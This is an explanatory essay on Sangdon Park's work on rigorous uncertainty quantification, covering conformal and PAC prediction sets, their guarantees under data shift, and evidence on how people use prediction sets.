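# Sangdon Park's Case for Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification as a Foundation of Trustworthy AI

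## What does Park argue, and why does uncertainty come first?

Sangdon Park is a machine learning researcher at POSTECH, a university in Pohang, South Korea. He works on uncertainty quantification, which measures how likely a model's answers are to be wrong. An ordinary classifier gives one answer to every question and doesn't reliably indicate when that answer is a guess. Park's methods instead give a list of candidate answers, or "I don't know" when the model has too little information. They come with a proof that, under stated conditions, the output is wrong no more than a certain fraction of the time.

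The methods serve Park's broader thesis that an AI system deserves trust when its makers have defined trust mathematically, stated their assumptions, and proved that the system meets the definition whenever the assumptions hold. Good test scores and the developer's reputation do not meet that standard.

According to Park's curriculum vitae, he received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2021 under the computer scientists Insup Lee and Osbert Bastani, who co-wrote much of his work. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where his work turned partly towards computer security, and joined POSTECH as an assistant professor in August 2023.

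### The argument

Park's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation Toward Safe AI*, starts from the observation that safety-critical systems act on predictors learned from examples, "which may not be always correct". More training data may make errors rarer, but a rule learned from a finite number of cases can still fail on the next one. The system around the predictor therefore needs an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is, which Park considered "crucial" to guaranteeing safety. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, Park, Dobriban and colleagues (2022) likewise described uncertainty quantification as "a key component" of models meant for safety-critical use.

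In *Uncertainty Learning for Trustworthy and Secure AI*, a talk at Seoul National University, Park (2023) said that AI had moved into safety-critical systems because it performed well, and warned of "careless deployment". A year later, in *Trustworthy AI*, a seminar at POSTECH, Park (2024) extended this concern from single models to whole systems, arguing that "a small untrustworthy AI component leads to catastrophic consequences" for the large system that contains it. He proposed having every component return a set of possible answers with a guarantee of correctness, then deriving a guarantee for the whole system from those of its parts. His two trial cases were a language model that answers with the help of documents fetched by a search step, and a service that feeds outside prices to a blockchain.

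The abstract of the 2024 seminar gives no example of such a catastrophe, but the engineering point is sound. If the search step fetches the wrong document, even an excellent language model will answer from the wrong text.

The argument has a gap, though, because knowing that a component's output is uncertain makes nobody safer unless another part of the system acts on that knowledge. If a car's detector returns "pedestrian or shadow", the car is safer only if the planning software brakes for both. Park is aware of this. In his *Trustworthy Machine Learning* lecture on selective prediction, he remarked that a set of answers "requires post-processing" by a person, and asked what a fully automated system could do instead. His answer was a model that gives its single best guess when that guess scores high enough and otherwise returns "I don't know".

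This also explains why uncertainty comes early in Park's thinking about safety. Braking, handing over to a human and asking for a second reading are all responses to doubt, and a raw model gives a poor signal of when to trigger them. Park, Dobriban and colleagues wrote on their conference poster for *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* that in a standard prediction "uncertainty is implicit". Their example was a picture that an ordinary predictor labels "brain", while the prediction set contains both "brain" and "sea turtle".

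### The basic terms, by way of a mushroom

Suppose a phone app identifies mushrooms from photographs. It scores every species it knows for each photograph, giving higher scores to more likely species. For example, it might give 0.55 to chanterelle, 0.30 to false chanterelle, 0.10 to jack-o'-lantern and less to each of the rest. The rule that produces these scores is called the *score function*. The scores look like probabilities, but a species with a score of 0.55 may not be the right one 55% of the time.

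An ordinary app would show only "chanterelle." A *prediction set* instead contains every species whose score reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 0.08, the user sees three names, two of which are good reasons not to pick the mushroom. With a threshold of 0.40, only the chanterelle remains. The contents of the set therefore depend on the threshold, and the scores alone give no basis for choosing one.

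The guidance comes from a *calibration set*, for example 99 photographs that the developers kept out of training and that an expert has labeled with the correct species. For each photograph, the developers record the score the app gave to the correct species. They sort these 99 scores from highest to lowest and use the ninetieth as the threshold. If a user's new picture is of the same sort as these 99, the score of its true species is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the score reaches the threshold and the set contains the true species. The *error rate*, the chance that the set misses the true species, is therefore 10% (ties between scores can only lower it). A developer who wants fewer errors can choose a score further down the list and accept larger sets.

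This is the simplest form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's scores into sets with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee depends on the new photograph being "the same sort of picture" as the earlier ones, a condition whose exact version is *exchangeability*. Data are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same however they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property. In the example, it means that nothing distinguishes the user's photograph from the 99 in the calibration set. If the expert's photographs all came from Finnish forests in September and the user is standing in a Spanish one in May, the condition fails and the 10% guarantee no longer holds.

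In his *Trustworthy Machine Learning* lecture on the method, Park stressed that it requires little else. The guarantee holds for any data distribution and any score function, so even a badly trained app reaches its 90%, but it does so by returning long lists. An app that always returned every species in the book would never miss the right one, but it would be useless, which is why Park's thesis asked for sets "small enough to be useful" as well as correct.

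The 10% is by definition an average over pictures, so the app may do much worse on a rare, poisonous species and better on common ones. It is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, so an unlucky batch of 99 could give a worse threshold. Park's methods mostly aim for a stricter guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), about the batch the developers actually collected.

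### Principles from cryptography

Park's demand for proof comes from cryptography. In the opening slides of a 2025 course at POSTECH, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, he took three "principles of modern cryptography" and replaced "security" with "trust". The resulting principles are formal definitions of trust, precise assumptions, and proofs of trust. The source is probably Katz and Lindell's textbook, which lists the same three principles in the same order. Its second principle is stricter than the one on Park's slide because it adds that assumptions should be as minimal as possible.

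The mushroom app fits the scheme well. The definition is "The set contains the true species at least 90% of the time", the assumption is exchangeability, and the proof consists of counting places in the ranking. Anyone who doubts the result can dispute a specific one of these three parts.

They would attack the assumption, and here the analogy weakens. Cryptographers typically assume that some computation is hard, such as recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a talk on guarantees in machine learning that was not aimed at Park, Szyller (2026) explained that this is a strong position because the mathematics is public and whoever breaks the scheme has solved a problem that nobody had solved before. MIT course material on cryptography and trust in machine learning calls this a "win-win", since either the scheme is secure or somebody has advanced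 science by breaking the assumption. Such an assumption may turn out to be false, but whether it is true does not depend on the country where a customer installs the software.

Park's central assumption is about where future data will come from, a fact about the world that can change the day after deployment without anybody noticing. No public contest can settle whether the assumption holds in advance, because the question is different for every deployment. If the assumption fails, for example because the season changes, the guarantee no longer holds, and nobody learns any mathematics from the failure.

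The difference arises because basic conformal prediction depends on an assumption about what the data will be like, not because its guarantee is probabilistic. Szyller sorted guarantees into empirical, statistical and formal ones, and classed PAC learning, the theory Park's guarantees draw on, as statistical, a level below cryptography. But Szyller also classed differential privacy as statistical and still called it a gold standard. Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation so that its output is almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. This guarantee is also probabilistic, but it holds for every dataset and against every adversary.

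The guarantee also doesn't cover somebody who picks pictures to fool the app, because the ranking argument assumes that photographs arrive by chance. The MIT recipe has a separate step for modelling the attacker. Park has worked on parts of this problem, and his 2023 talk covered redundant systems in which some sources send arbitrary false data.

Cryptography also depends on assumptions about the world, so the contrast is less clear than it looks to Park's critics. Besides computational hardness, the MIT material lists the assumptions that not everyone colludes, that some physical fact holds, and that the hardware can be trusted. Szyller also pointed out that cryptography, despite its proofs, relies on validation programmes, audits and checks for information leaking through the hardware.

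Park's best reply is that people can check or weaken an assumption once it is written down. He has done both. A 2022 paper with Sooyong Jang, Lee and Bastani tests incoming data for a change in the inputs. His doctoral thesis had already weakened the assumption that training and deployment data come from the same distribution, by allowing the frequency of inputs to change. This fits the clause about minimal assumptions that the slide leaves out. The reply is strong against the usual alternative, which is to test a system and report that it did well. Szyller complained that security testing "doesn't provide any bound", and a test report rarely gives the conditions under which its result stops being valid.

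But the reply has limits. A check on the inputs can only raise an alarm after enough unusual inputs have arrived, and it cannot detect a change in the correct answers, which requires fresh labels. Weakening one assumption also tends to introduce another. The thesis, for example, had to assume that the input distributions were smooth. The principles require Park to state this assumption openly, which is a merit, but the assumption may still be false.

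### From "safe AI" to "AI alignment"

As the mathematics developed, Park changed the name for its purpose. Park's 2021 thesis had "Safe AI" in its title, and the CV lists a July 2022 talk as "PAC Prediction Sets for AI Safety". From March 2023 Park toured Korean universities with a talk on "Trustworthy and Secure AI", and most of the 2024 titles contain "trustworthy" or "trustworthiness", whether the subject was language models, security or military AI. By July 2025 the CV listed "AI Alignment" as a research interest alongside trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 Park's homepage joined the two terms with a slash. In a 2026 lecture, *AI Security*, Park called theoretical guarantees the "missing piece" that remains after training on human feedback and after safeguards, which are filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

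Park's CV lists a July 2022 invited talk at an uncertainty quantification workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. However, the speaker list for ICML's *Workshop on Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2022) includes Insup Lee and not Park, and the abstract on the conference site is for Lee's *PAC Prediction Sets* (2022). The abstract describes joint work, and Park's thesis would support Lee's remark there that uncertainty estimates may matter most when the data change.

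The lab's website changed in the same direction as the talks. On 4 February 2026 its research menu had six entries, with "Uncertainty Quantification" at the top, followed by machine unlearning (making a model forget particular training examples), red teaming, robotics, code generation and language models. By 21 February it listed only red teaming, "Physical AI Safety" and "Foundation of AI Alignment". The menu gives only titles, and four other entries disappeared along with "Uncertainty Quantification", so the change doesn't establish that the lab now treats uncertainty quantification as the foundation of alignment.

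Park's teaching suggests a more limited claim, that uncertainty is the largest of several trust topics. The schedule in Park (2025), in *Trustworthy ML (2025 Spring)*, gives five sessions to conformal and selective prediction, directly after the learning theory. Adversarial robustness, differential privacy and unlearning get three each, and fairness gets one. The opening slides match each topic to its own kind of failure: conformal and selective prediction to hallucination, differential privacy to leaks of personal data, and fairness to bias. A prediction set with a perfect guarantee can still leak a patient's record. The topics share a sequence that Park asks students to remember, from a definition of trustworthiness to an algorithm that achieves it and then a guarantee for the algorithm. That sequence is the best candidate for a foundation in Park's account, and uncertainty quantification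 is the area in which he has developed it furthest.

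## How does a PAC prediction set work, and what does it add to conformal prediction?

The ordinary conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so it gives no firm assurance about the single threshold that developers compute from their own calibration set and may use for millions of predictions. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* with an algorithm whose guarantee applies to that threshold.

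### The algorithm

The algorithm needs three separate sets of labelled examples. It trains a neural network on the first in the usual way, which tends to produce overconfident scores. It uses the second to correct those scores by *temperature scaling*, which fits a single number that sharpens or flattens all the network's probabilities. The third is the calibration set.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels for a single picture, but it can change the order of scores across pictures, which matters because the same threshold applies to every picture. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 for a blurred photograph, and 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for a sharp one. Any threshold low enough to admit the sharp photograph's second label also admits all three labels for the blurred one. After strong flattening, the sharp photograph's scores approach 1/2, 1/2 and 0,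 so a threshold of 2/5 admits its first two labels and none of the blurred photograph's. The guarantee holds with or without this step, which only affects the size of the sets.

For an input x, the prediction set contains every label y whose score f(x, y) reaches the threshold τ:

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ τ }

A calibration error is a calibration example whose correct label scores below τ. Raising τ makes the sets smaller and the errors more frequent, so the algorithm looks for the highest τ that it can justify. The user chooses ε, the highest acceptable error rate, and δ, the acceptable risk of an unlucky calibration set. For n calibration examples, the algorithm finds the largest number of errors k for which

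Σ (from i = 0 to k) of (n choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ

The left side is the chance of k or fewer errors in n independent trials when each trial goes wrong with probability ε. The algorithm then sorts the calibration examples by the score of their correct label, lowest first, and uses the score of example k + 1 as the threshold, so exactly k examples fall below it. If even zero errors would fail the test, the version Park teaches in *Trustworthy Machine Learning PAC Conformal Prediction* sets τ to zero and returns every label.

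The resulting guarantee has one probability inside another:

P over calibration sets [ P over new examples ( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets give a threshold whose prediction sets contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

### Why one threshold makes the bound tight

The proof is short because the sets are nested: lowering the threshold can add labels to a set but never remove any. The true error rate therefore can't fall as the threshold rises, and at some critical threshold it equals ε. The algorithm fails only if it picks a threshold above that point. A higher threshold makes at least as many calibration errors as a lower one, so in every failure the critical threshold must also have made k errors or fewer. At the critical threshold each calibration example is an error with probability ε, independently of the rest. The chance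 of k errors or fewer is then the sum above, which the algorithm has kept below δ. (The proof assumes that scores don't tie. If they do, a slightly lower threshold solves the problem.)

The argument only has to consider one fixed threshold. For a model with many adjustable parameters, designers must rule out a lucky result for every rule the model might have learned. General-purpose bounds from learning theory are looser because they guard against this even when there is only one parameter. Park and colleagues compared their test with the standard bound of this kind, the VC bound, which subtracts a safety margin from the target error rate. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 33 percentage points, which rules out a 10% target. In their main image test, with 20,000 examples, the margin was still about 3.5 points. This exceeded the 1% target, so the VC bound gave them no usable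 threshold.

### An example with 100 photographs

Suppose the mushroom app now has 100 calibration photographs and a target error rate of 10%. Under the ordinary rule in Park's *Trustworthy Machine Learning Conformal Prediction*, the developers can allow 9 calibration errors. The set then contains the true species in 91 of the 101 possible places in the ranking, or 90.1% of the time.

That figure is an average over batches. When the true error rate is exactly 10%, a batch of 100 has 9 errors or fewer about 45% of the time. By the argument above, the ordinary rule has the same chance of picking a threshold whose true error rate exceeds 10%. In about one batch in eighteen, the threshold's true error rate exceeds 15%.

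The PAC version with δ = 0.05 allows only 4 errors, because the chance of 4 or fewer is 2.4%, while the chance of 5 or fewer is 5.8%, just over the 5% limit. The risk of choosing a threshold with a true error rate above 10% therefore drops from 45% to 2.4%. However, the lists are longer, since the true error rate now averages about 5%, half of what the developers said they could accept.

The ordinary method with a 5% target also tolerates 4 errors in 100, and it returns exactly the same sets. The PAC method therefore produces the same kind of set, but it also lets developers calculate how strict they must be to have 95% confidence in the threshold they are about to ship. This is useful to anyone who has to approve a finished product, such as a hospital or a regulator.

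As data accumulate, the error rate the PAC rule allows gets closer to the ordinary rule's. With 1,000 photographs, the ordinary rule tolerates 99 errors and the PAC rule about 84. With fewer than 29, the PAC rule cannot be satisfied, because even a perfect record is convincing only if 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. The PAC guarantee also needs a slightly stronger assumption. Park points out that it requires independent draws from one distribution, whereas the ordinary guarantee needs only exchangeability.

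### What the tests found

Park and colleagues ran their three main tests with a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.00001. The first used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 20,000 calibration images. At that size the binomial test allows roughly 140 errors, or 0.7%, so the measured error rates should fall somewhat below the target. The rate was 0.66% for the network AlexNet, 0.61% for GoogLeNet, and under 1% for a third network, ResNet.

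The researchers plotted the set sizes instead of listing averages. ResNet's sets were much larger for pictures it mislabelled. The networks with lower classification error (47.8% for AlexNet, 29.4% for GoogLeNet, 21.3% for ResNet) had smaller sets. Temperature scaling shrank the largest ResNet sets but made GoogLeNet's sets bigger, so it is worth testing a network with and without it.

The second test followed an object through a video. The network predicts a box around the object in each frame, and the prediction set is a region of possible boxes, which the researchers drew as one box enclosing them. They used 99 videos and reported 22,761 calibration pairs of neighbouring frames in the text, though a caption gives 5,000. Either number overstates the evidence, because neighbouring frames of one video are almost the same picture and the pairs are therefore far from independent. This makes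 the 0.00001 hard to take literally here.

The third test used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is standard in robot control research. The model predicted the runner's next 20 states, and the researchers used 5,000 recorded runs for calibration. Because errors compound over 20 steps, they added up the predicted variances step by step, which made the sets smaller than using each step's variance alone. Temperature scaling helped even more. On both ImageNet and the half-cheetah, they also tried the obvious alternative of treating the network's probabilities as accurate and adding answers to the set until their probabilities totaled 99%. This missed the target in every case. It came closest on ImageNet after temperature scaling, but its sets were still much larger than the PAC method's.

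The guarantee allows for occasional failure, which may have happened on one of two small regression datasets, where the measured error was 12.5% against a 10% target. Park and colleagues attribute this to the looser δ of 0.05 they used there, but measured error on a small test set can also exceed the target by chance.

The control experiment reflects Park's long-standing interest in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Park had already worked with James Weimer and Lee on classifiers that withstand tampered training data (*Resilient Linear Classification*, 2017). *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) applied related binomial bounds to safe planning from camera images.

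### How much of this was new?

In his lecture, Park traces the form of the guarantee to Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 worked out how large a sample must be to set tolerance limits. Tolerance limits bound a range that contains at least a stated share of a population with a stated probability, for example 90% of the bolts from a factory with 95% confidence. A PAC prediction set gives the same kind of guarantee for the scores of correct labels.

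Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, brought the idea into that field in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). He showed that the common version of the method, which sets aside a calibration set, automatically has this "training-conditional" validity. The error rate for a given calibration set may exceed the nominal target, but a large excess is unlikely. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes the chance of a significant excess as vanishingly small. In the mushroom example, likewise, the ordinary rule often missed the 10% target, but its error rate rarely exceeded 15%.

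Park and colleagues wrote that their main bound "can be shown to be equivalent" to Vovk's, and Park's slides credit Vovk with the original proof. Their contribution was to make the result usable for deep networks. They combined it with temperature scaling, gave an efficient algorithm, extended it to learned models of a robot's motion, and treated choosing the threshold as a PAC learning problem. The last step matters most for Park's later work because it lets other bounds from learning theory replace the binomial one when the problem changes.

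Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, also used nested sets and two probabilities, but replaced the count of misses with a more general loss, such as the share of a polyp left outside the predicted region. The 2020 paper is therefore best seen as an early and practical member of a family of methods. The criticisms below apply to the whole family, and none of the critics discussed here singles out Park.

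### An average can hide a badly served group

Suppose 90% of mushroom photographs are sharp and 10% are blurred. If the sets miss the true species for 5% of the sharp pictures and 55% of the blurred ones, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. The app meets its 10% error limit, yet it fails on more than half of the blurred pictures. The PAC version allows the same uneven spread of errors, because δ only protects against an unlucky calibration set.

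In the 2020 paper, Park and colleagues tested the method on hospital alarms from monitors attached to children of about one year old, using 1,000 alarms for calibration and a 2% error target. The system would silence an alarm if its prediction set contained only "false alarm". Its overall error rate on test data was 1.59%, within the target. It silenced 176 of 630 false alarms, which would give nurses some relief, but also 13 of 187 true ones. Those 13 were its only errors, so the error rate was zero for false alarms and 7% for true ones.

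The authors also wrote that a silenced alarm would be false with probability at least 1 − ε, here 98%. The guarantee doesn't imply this, because it limits wrongly silenced alarms to 2% of all alarms, not of silenced alarms. Of the 189 alarms the system silenced, 6.9% were real.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every single input. Park labels this "Hopeless" on his slides, citing Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites Vovk and a 2021 paper by Barber and colleagues for the same conclusion, that it can't be done without assumptions about the distribution. The intuition is that a calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question. Without an assumption that similar inputs have similar answers, the other examples give no information about this one, and only a uselessly large set is safe. Hullman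 and colleagues add that applied papers sometimes still call conformal sets "personalized".

Developers can name the groups they care about and calibrate each one separately. The app would have one threshold for sharp pictures and another for blurred ones. In the hospital, a separate threshold for the label "true alarm" would limit the share of true alarms that the system silences, though it would probably silence fewer false ones too. This is a good remedy, but each group needs at least 29 examples of its own for a 10% target at δ = 0.05, or 36 if a single 95% guarantee has to cover both groups. With 100 random photographs, the app would have only about ten blurred ones, so for any blurred picture it would have to return the full list of species. The developers also have to think of the groups beforehand.

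Equal error rates may not produce equal benefits either. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 600 people on three classification tasks. A quarter of the participants worked without help, and the rest saw prediction sets. When the task was to recognise emotions in recorded speech, sets with a single threshold raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for female speakers and 36% for male speakers. After the researchers calibrated the two groups separately, the gains were 43% and 12%. Separate calibration equalised the error rates by giving the harder group larger sets, which helped people less. The gap between groups widened in all three tasks, although not every result for a single group was statistically significant. Group-wise calibration is still the right tool when the harm comes from missing the truth,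 as with the alarms, but equal error rates are a poor measure of fairness when a person has to choose from the set.

### Do people decide better with a set?

The evidence is mixed, and differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement. The best result for prediction sets comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 450 people to work without help, with the model's three most likely labels, or with a conformal set that had the same error rate as those three labels. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed lists of three. When they labelled the emotion in Reddit comments, for example, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the fixed lists. They were not consistently faster. In two of the three tasks, the model's top guess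 was more accurate than the people it assisted, so the experiment supports giving people conformal sets when a human must make the decision, but it isn't a reason to put a human in charge.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave 600 people a much harder task, with 1,000 possible labels instead of 10 or 20. Some of the pictures had artificial blur, snow or frost. On the easy pictures with these distortions, people with sets scored 79.5%, while people who saw only the model's top guess and its probability scored 89.6%. On the hard ones with sets of about 30 labels, people with sets scored 45.1%, compared with 16.9% for people with the single guess and 23.6% for people with no help. When the sets grew to about 91 labels, people did no better with them than with no help.

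Short sets seem to help, while long ones take more attention. Cresswell and Sui's group found the same within one task, where accuracy dropped from 59.1% to 56.9% after they increased the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. This counts somewhat against the PAC version, which produces longer sets to provide a stronger guarantee. None of these trials compared the two versions directly, but the PAC version's disadvantage should be small when the calibration set is large.

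Another option is to forbid answers from outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people and found that they were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose an answer outside it. However, if the set omits the correct answer, a person who would have chosen it alone is forced to answer wrongly. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, confirmed a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm.

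Hullman and colleagues think a more basic problem than length is that a set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. Someone who cares about average results therefore has no single best way to use it. A doctor who sees "eczema, psoriasis, melanoma" still has to judge how likely each one is. The doctor may also have information about the patient that the model lacks, and the guarantee doesn't account for it. The sets may also contain answers that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts gave to the same cells, and found that the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

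Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues (2025) that the best strategy for someone who wants to limit the worst case is to treat every member of the set as possible and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The self-driving car in the 2020 paper would use its sets this way, avoiding every path that a pedestrian might take. The same paper also suggests sets for doctors making a diagnosis, where the benefit depends on how short the list is and what the doctor does with it. Park's case for prediction sets is therefore stronger for machines that can act cautiously on a whole set than for people who must pick one answer from it.

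## Does the guarantee survive when the data change?

All the guarantees so far assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The first change Park tackled was *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. The mushroom app would face covariate shift if its customers took blurrier photographs than the expert who took the calibration photographs.

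### Thinning out the calibration set

A 2022 method by Park and colleagues turns the old calibration set into one that resembles the new data. It uses the *importance weight* of each input, which is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the calibration data. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs are sharp and 10% are blurred, but customers send equal numbers of each. A sharp photograph has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a blurred one has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

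The algorithm keeps each calibration example with probability w/b, where w is the example's weight and b is the largest weight. Here it keeps every blurred photograph and about one in nine sharp ones, which leaves about 100 of each kind from the original 1,000. The kept photographs behave like independent draws from the deployment data, so the developers can run the usual PAC algorithm on them and the original proof applies.

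This method keeps only m/b of the m examples on average, so with b = 10, about 2,000 of 20,000 remain. With a 10% target and δ = 0.05, the PAC rule allows about 84 errors in the original 1,000 mushroom photographs (8.4%) but only 12 in the remaining 200 (6%). The stricter limit makes the lists longer.

Developers rarely know the true weights, so the full method uses a range for each. It trains a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, and uses its output to sort the inputs into bins of similar weight. The counts in each bin give a lower and an upper limit for the weight. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm assigns the upper limit to every example whose correct label the prediction set misses, and the lower limit to every example whose correct label it includes. A threshold that passes with these weights would also pass with the true ones, provided the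 true weights lie within the limits. The method allots half of δ to the risk that they don't.

### Results on shifted images

Park and colleagues tested the method on DomainNet, a collection of images showing 345 kinds of object in six styles. They calibrated on 50,000 images from all six styles and tested on one style at a time. They also calibrated on 20,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, which have 1,000 possible labels, and tested on two sets of altered pictures. These were ImageNet-C13, which has 13 kinds of artificial distortion, and a set altered by an attack designed to fool the network. The target error was 10%, with δ = 0.00001. The figures below are averages over 100 trials.

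| Deployment images | Unadjusted error | Unadjusted set size | New method's error | New method's set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 15.4 | 7.6% | 52.8 |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% | 5.9 | 6.7% | 6.1 |
| Photographs | 7.9% | 8.7 | 6.8% | 11.8 |
| Clip art | 10.5% | 10.2 | 6.0% | 25.7 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |
| ImageNet-C13 | 12.7% | 9.3 | 6.1% | 35.8 |
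| ImageNet under attack | 9.0% | 5.5 | 4.9% | 13.9 |

The unadjusted method missed the target in five of the eight shifts, and the new method met it in all eight. However, its sets were much less informative on some shifts than on others. They contained less than 4% of the possible labels on ImageNet-C13 but 63% on infographics.

A simpler method with the same guarantee did worse. It aims for an error rate of ε/b on the calibration data, because the error rate in deployment can't exceed b times that rate. In four of the eight shifts, it returned every label.

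The attack raised the original network's classification error to 99.97%, and retraining with unlabelled attacked pictures reduced it to 28.05% before any prediction sets were used. The result therefore covers an attack that the developers have already seen, but not an attacker who later switches methods.

### When a valid set is too long to use

A list of 216 labels is hard to act on. A robot that treated all 216 objects as possible could do little except stop. In the image-labelling experiment described earlier, people did no better with lists of about 91 labels than with no help.

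The list is arguably long because the model is poor. Park and colleagues write on their conference poster, "The size represents uncertainty", and the network mislabelled 71.28% of the infographics, compared with 37.16% of the sketches. The unadjusted method's shorter lists were more convenient but unreliable, since they omitted the true label more than a third of the time.

This reply works well for infographics and less well elsewhere. Park and colleagues also tried a version that used a single best estimate of each weight instead of the worst case. On infographics it still returned 177.4 labels, with an error rate of 10.7%, so most of the length came from the poor network. On ImageNet-C13 it returned 15.9 labels, with an error rate of 9.5%, so more than half of the new method's 35.8 labels came from caution about the weights. That caution was useful, because the simpler version has no guarantee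 and missed the target in three of the eight shifts. But a user who sees only a long list can't tell whether the model is poor or the weights are uncertain.

If a developer treats any list of more than ten labels as "I don't know", the 10% guarantee does not apply to the short lists alone, because it covers all the lists together. A system that abstains needs a guarantee about the answers it does give, which Park later pursued for language models.

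### What the proof depends on

The proof assumes that the relation between picture and species stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover some ordinary changes. Different mushrooms grow in spring, so the kind of picture that nearly always showed a chanterelle in September may usually show another species in May, and reweighting the pictures can't correct for this.

The weights must also be bounded, which requires that anything that occurs in deployment had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Distorted pictures violate this if the calibration set contains only clean ones. To deal with this, Park and colleagues retrained the network so that clean and distorted pictures produced similar internal features, then applied the method to those 2,048 features instead of the pixels. The guarantee then requires the features to relate to the labels in the same way for both kinds of picture,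 which the retraining doesn't ensure.

Developers also need unlabelled examples from deployment. These are easy to collect, but only after the change has begun, so the guarantee doesn't cover the first users affected.

The hardest condition to check is smoothness. The limits on the weights are valid only if the probability densities of both datasets are nearly constant within each bin, up to an allowance called E. In general, the number of bins needed to ensure this grows exponentially with the number of features. Park and colleagues used ten bins, set E to 0.001 by hand, and left its "rigorous estimation" to future work. Their tests met the error target even with E = 0, which is encouraging, but Park's programme aims to improve on this kind of empirical evidence. By the standards of his course, the assumption is precise and the proof is sound, but nobody has shown that the assumption held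 in these experiments.

### No useful guarantee for a wholly unknown shift

A better method can't simply drop the smoothness condition, because Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) proved in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* that PAC sets are uninformative when developers know nothing about the weights. Edgar Dobriban is also an author of the covariate-shift method, so this result comes from within the research programme.

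Suppose a method has a PAC guarantee for every possible covariate shift. Then for practically every possible answer y, and whatever the true distribution is,

P( y ∉ C(X) ) ≤ ε + δ

where X is a random input from deployment. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, practically every answer has to appear in at least 85% of the sets, however absurd it is. A model that predicts blood pressure would have to include almost any given number in 85% of its sets. Roughly speaking, a finite sample can't rule out weights that vary so erratically that the calibration labels reveal nothing about deployment. A smoothness condition excludes such cases, so Park's method needs either that condition or another one that does the same job.

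Qiu and colleagues weakened the guarantee instead. Their method, PredSet-1Step, is *asymptotically* PAC, meaning that the probability of getting a good threshold approaches 1 − δ as the amount of data grows. It estimates two functions, the importance weight and the chance that a prediction set misses the truth for a given input. It uses them to estimate the error rate in deployment, corrects that estimate for bias, and picks the highest threshold whose estimated error rate, plus a margin for uncertainty, is acceptable. How far the probability falls short of 1 − δ depends on the product of the errors in the two function estimates, so a good estimate of one can partly compensate for a poor estimate of the other.

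They applied it to HIV risk in South Africa, using labelled data from urban and rural communities and deploying it in peri-urban ones, where HIV prevalence was very different. The method achieved its intended coverage there. But a developer with a fixed dataset can't tell from the guarantee how far the actual confidence falls below 95%. Park's version gives an exact figure, but that figure is only as reliable as E.

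### Other kinds of change

The mushroom app's change of season is closer to *label shift*, in which the species become more or less common but each one looks the same as before. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents a separate method for this case. The method uses the calibration data to estimate how often the classifier mistakes one label for another, then counts how often the classifier predicts each label on new, unlabelled data. These error rates and counts give a system of linear equations for the new label frequencies. Because every number in the equations is an estimate, the method puts an interval around each one and carries the intervals through every step of the solution.

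This removes the need for E, but the equations must have a unique solution, which generally requires a classifier that is reasonably accurate on every label. The method met its error target on all five datasets, although the target for chest X-rays was a lenient 30%. When the shift was small and data were limited, its sets were about as large as those of a much cruder method. Developers also have to know which kind of shift they face, because one method assumes that the meaning of each picture stays the same, while the other assumes that the appearance of each species does.

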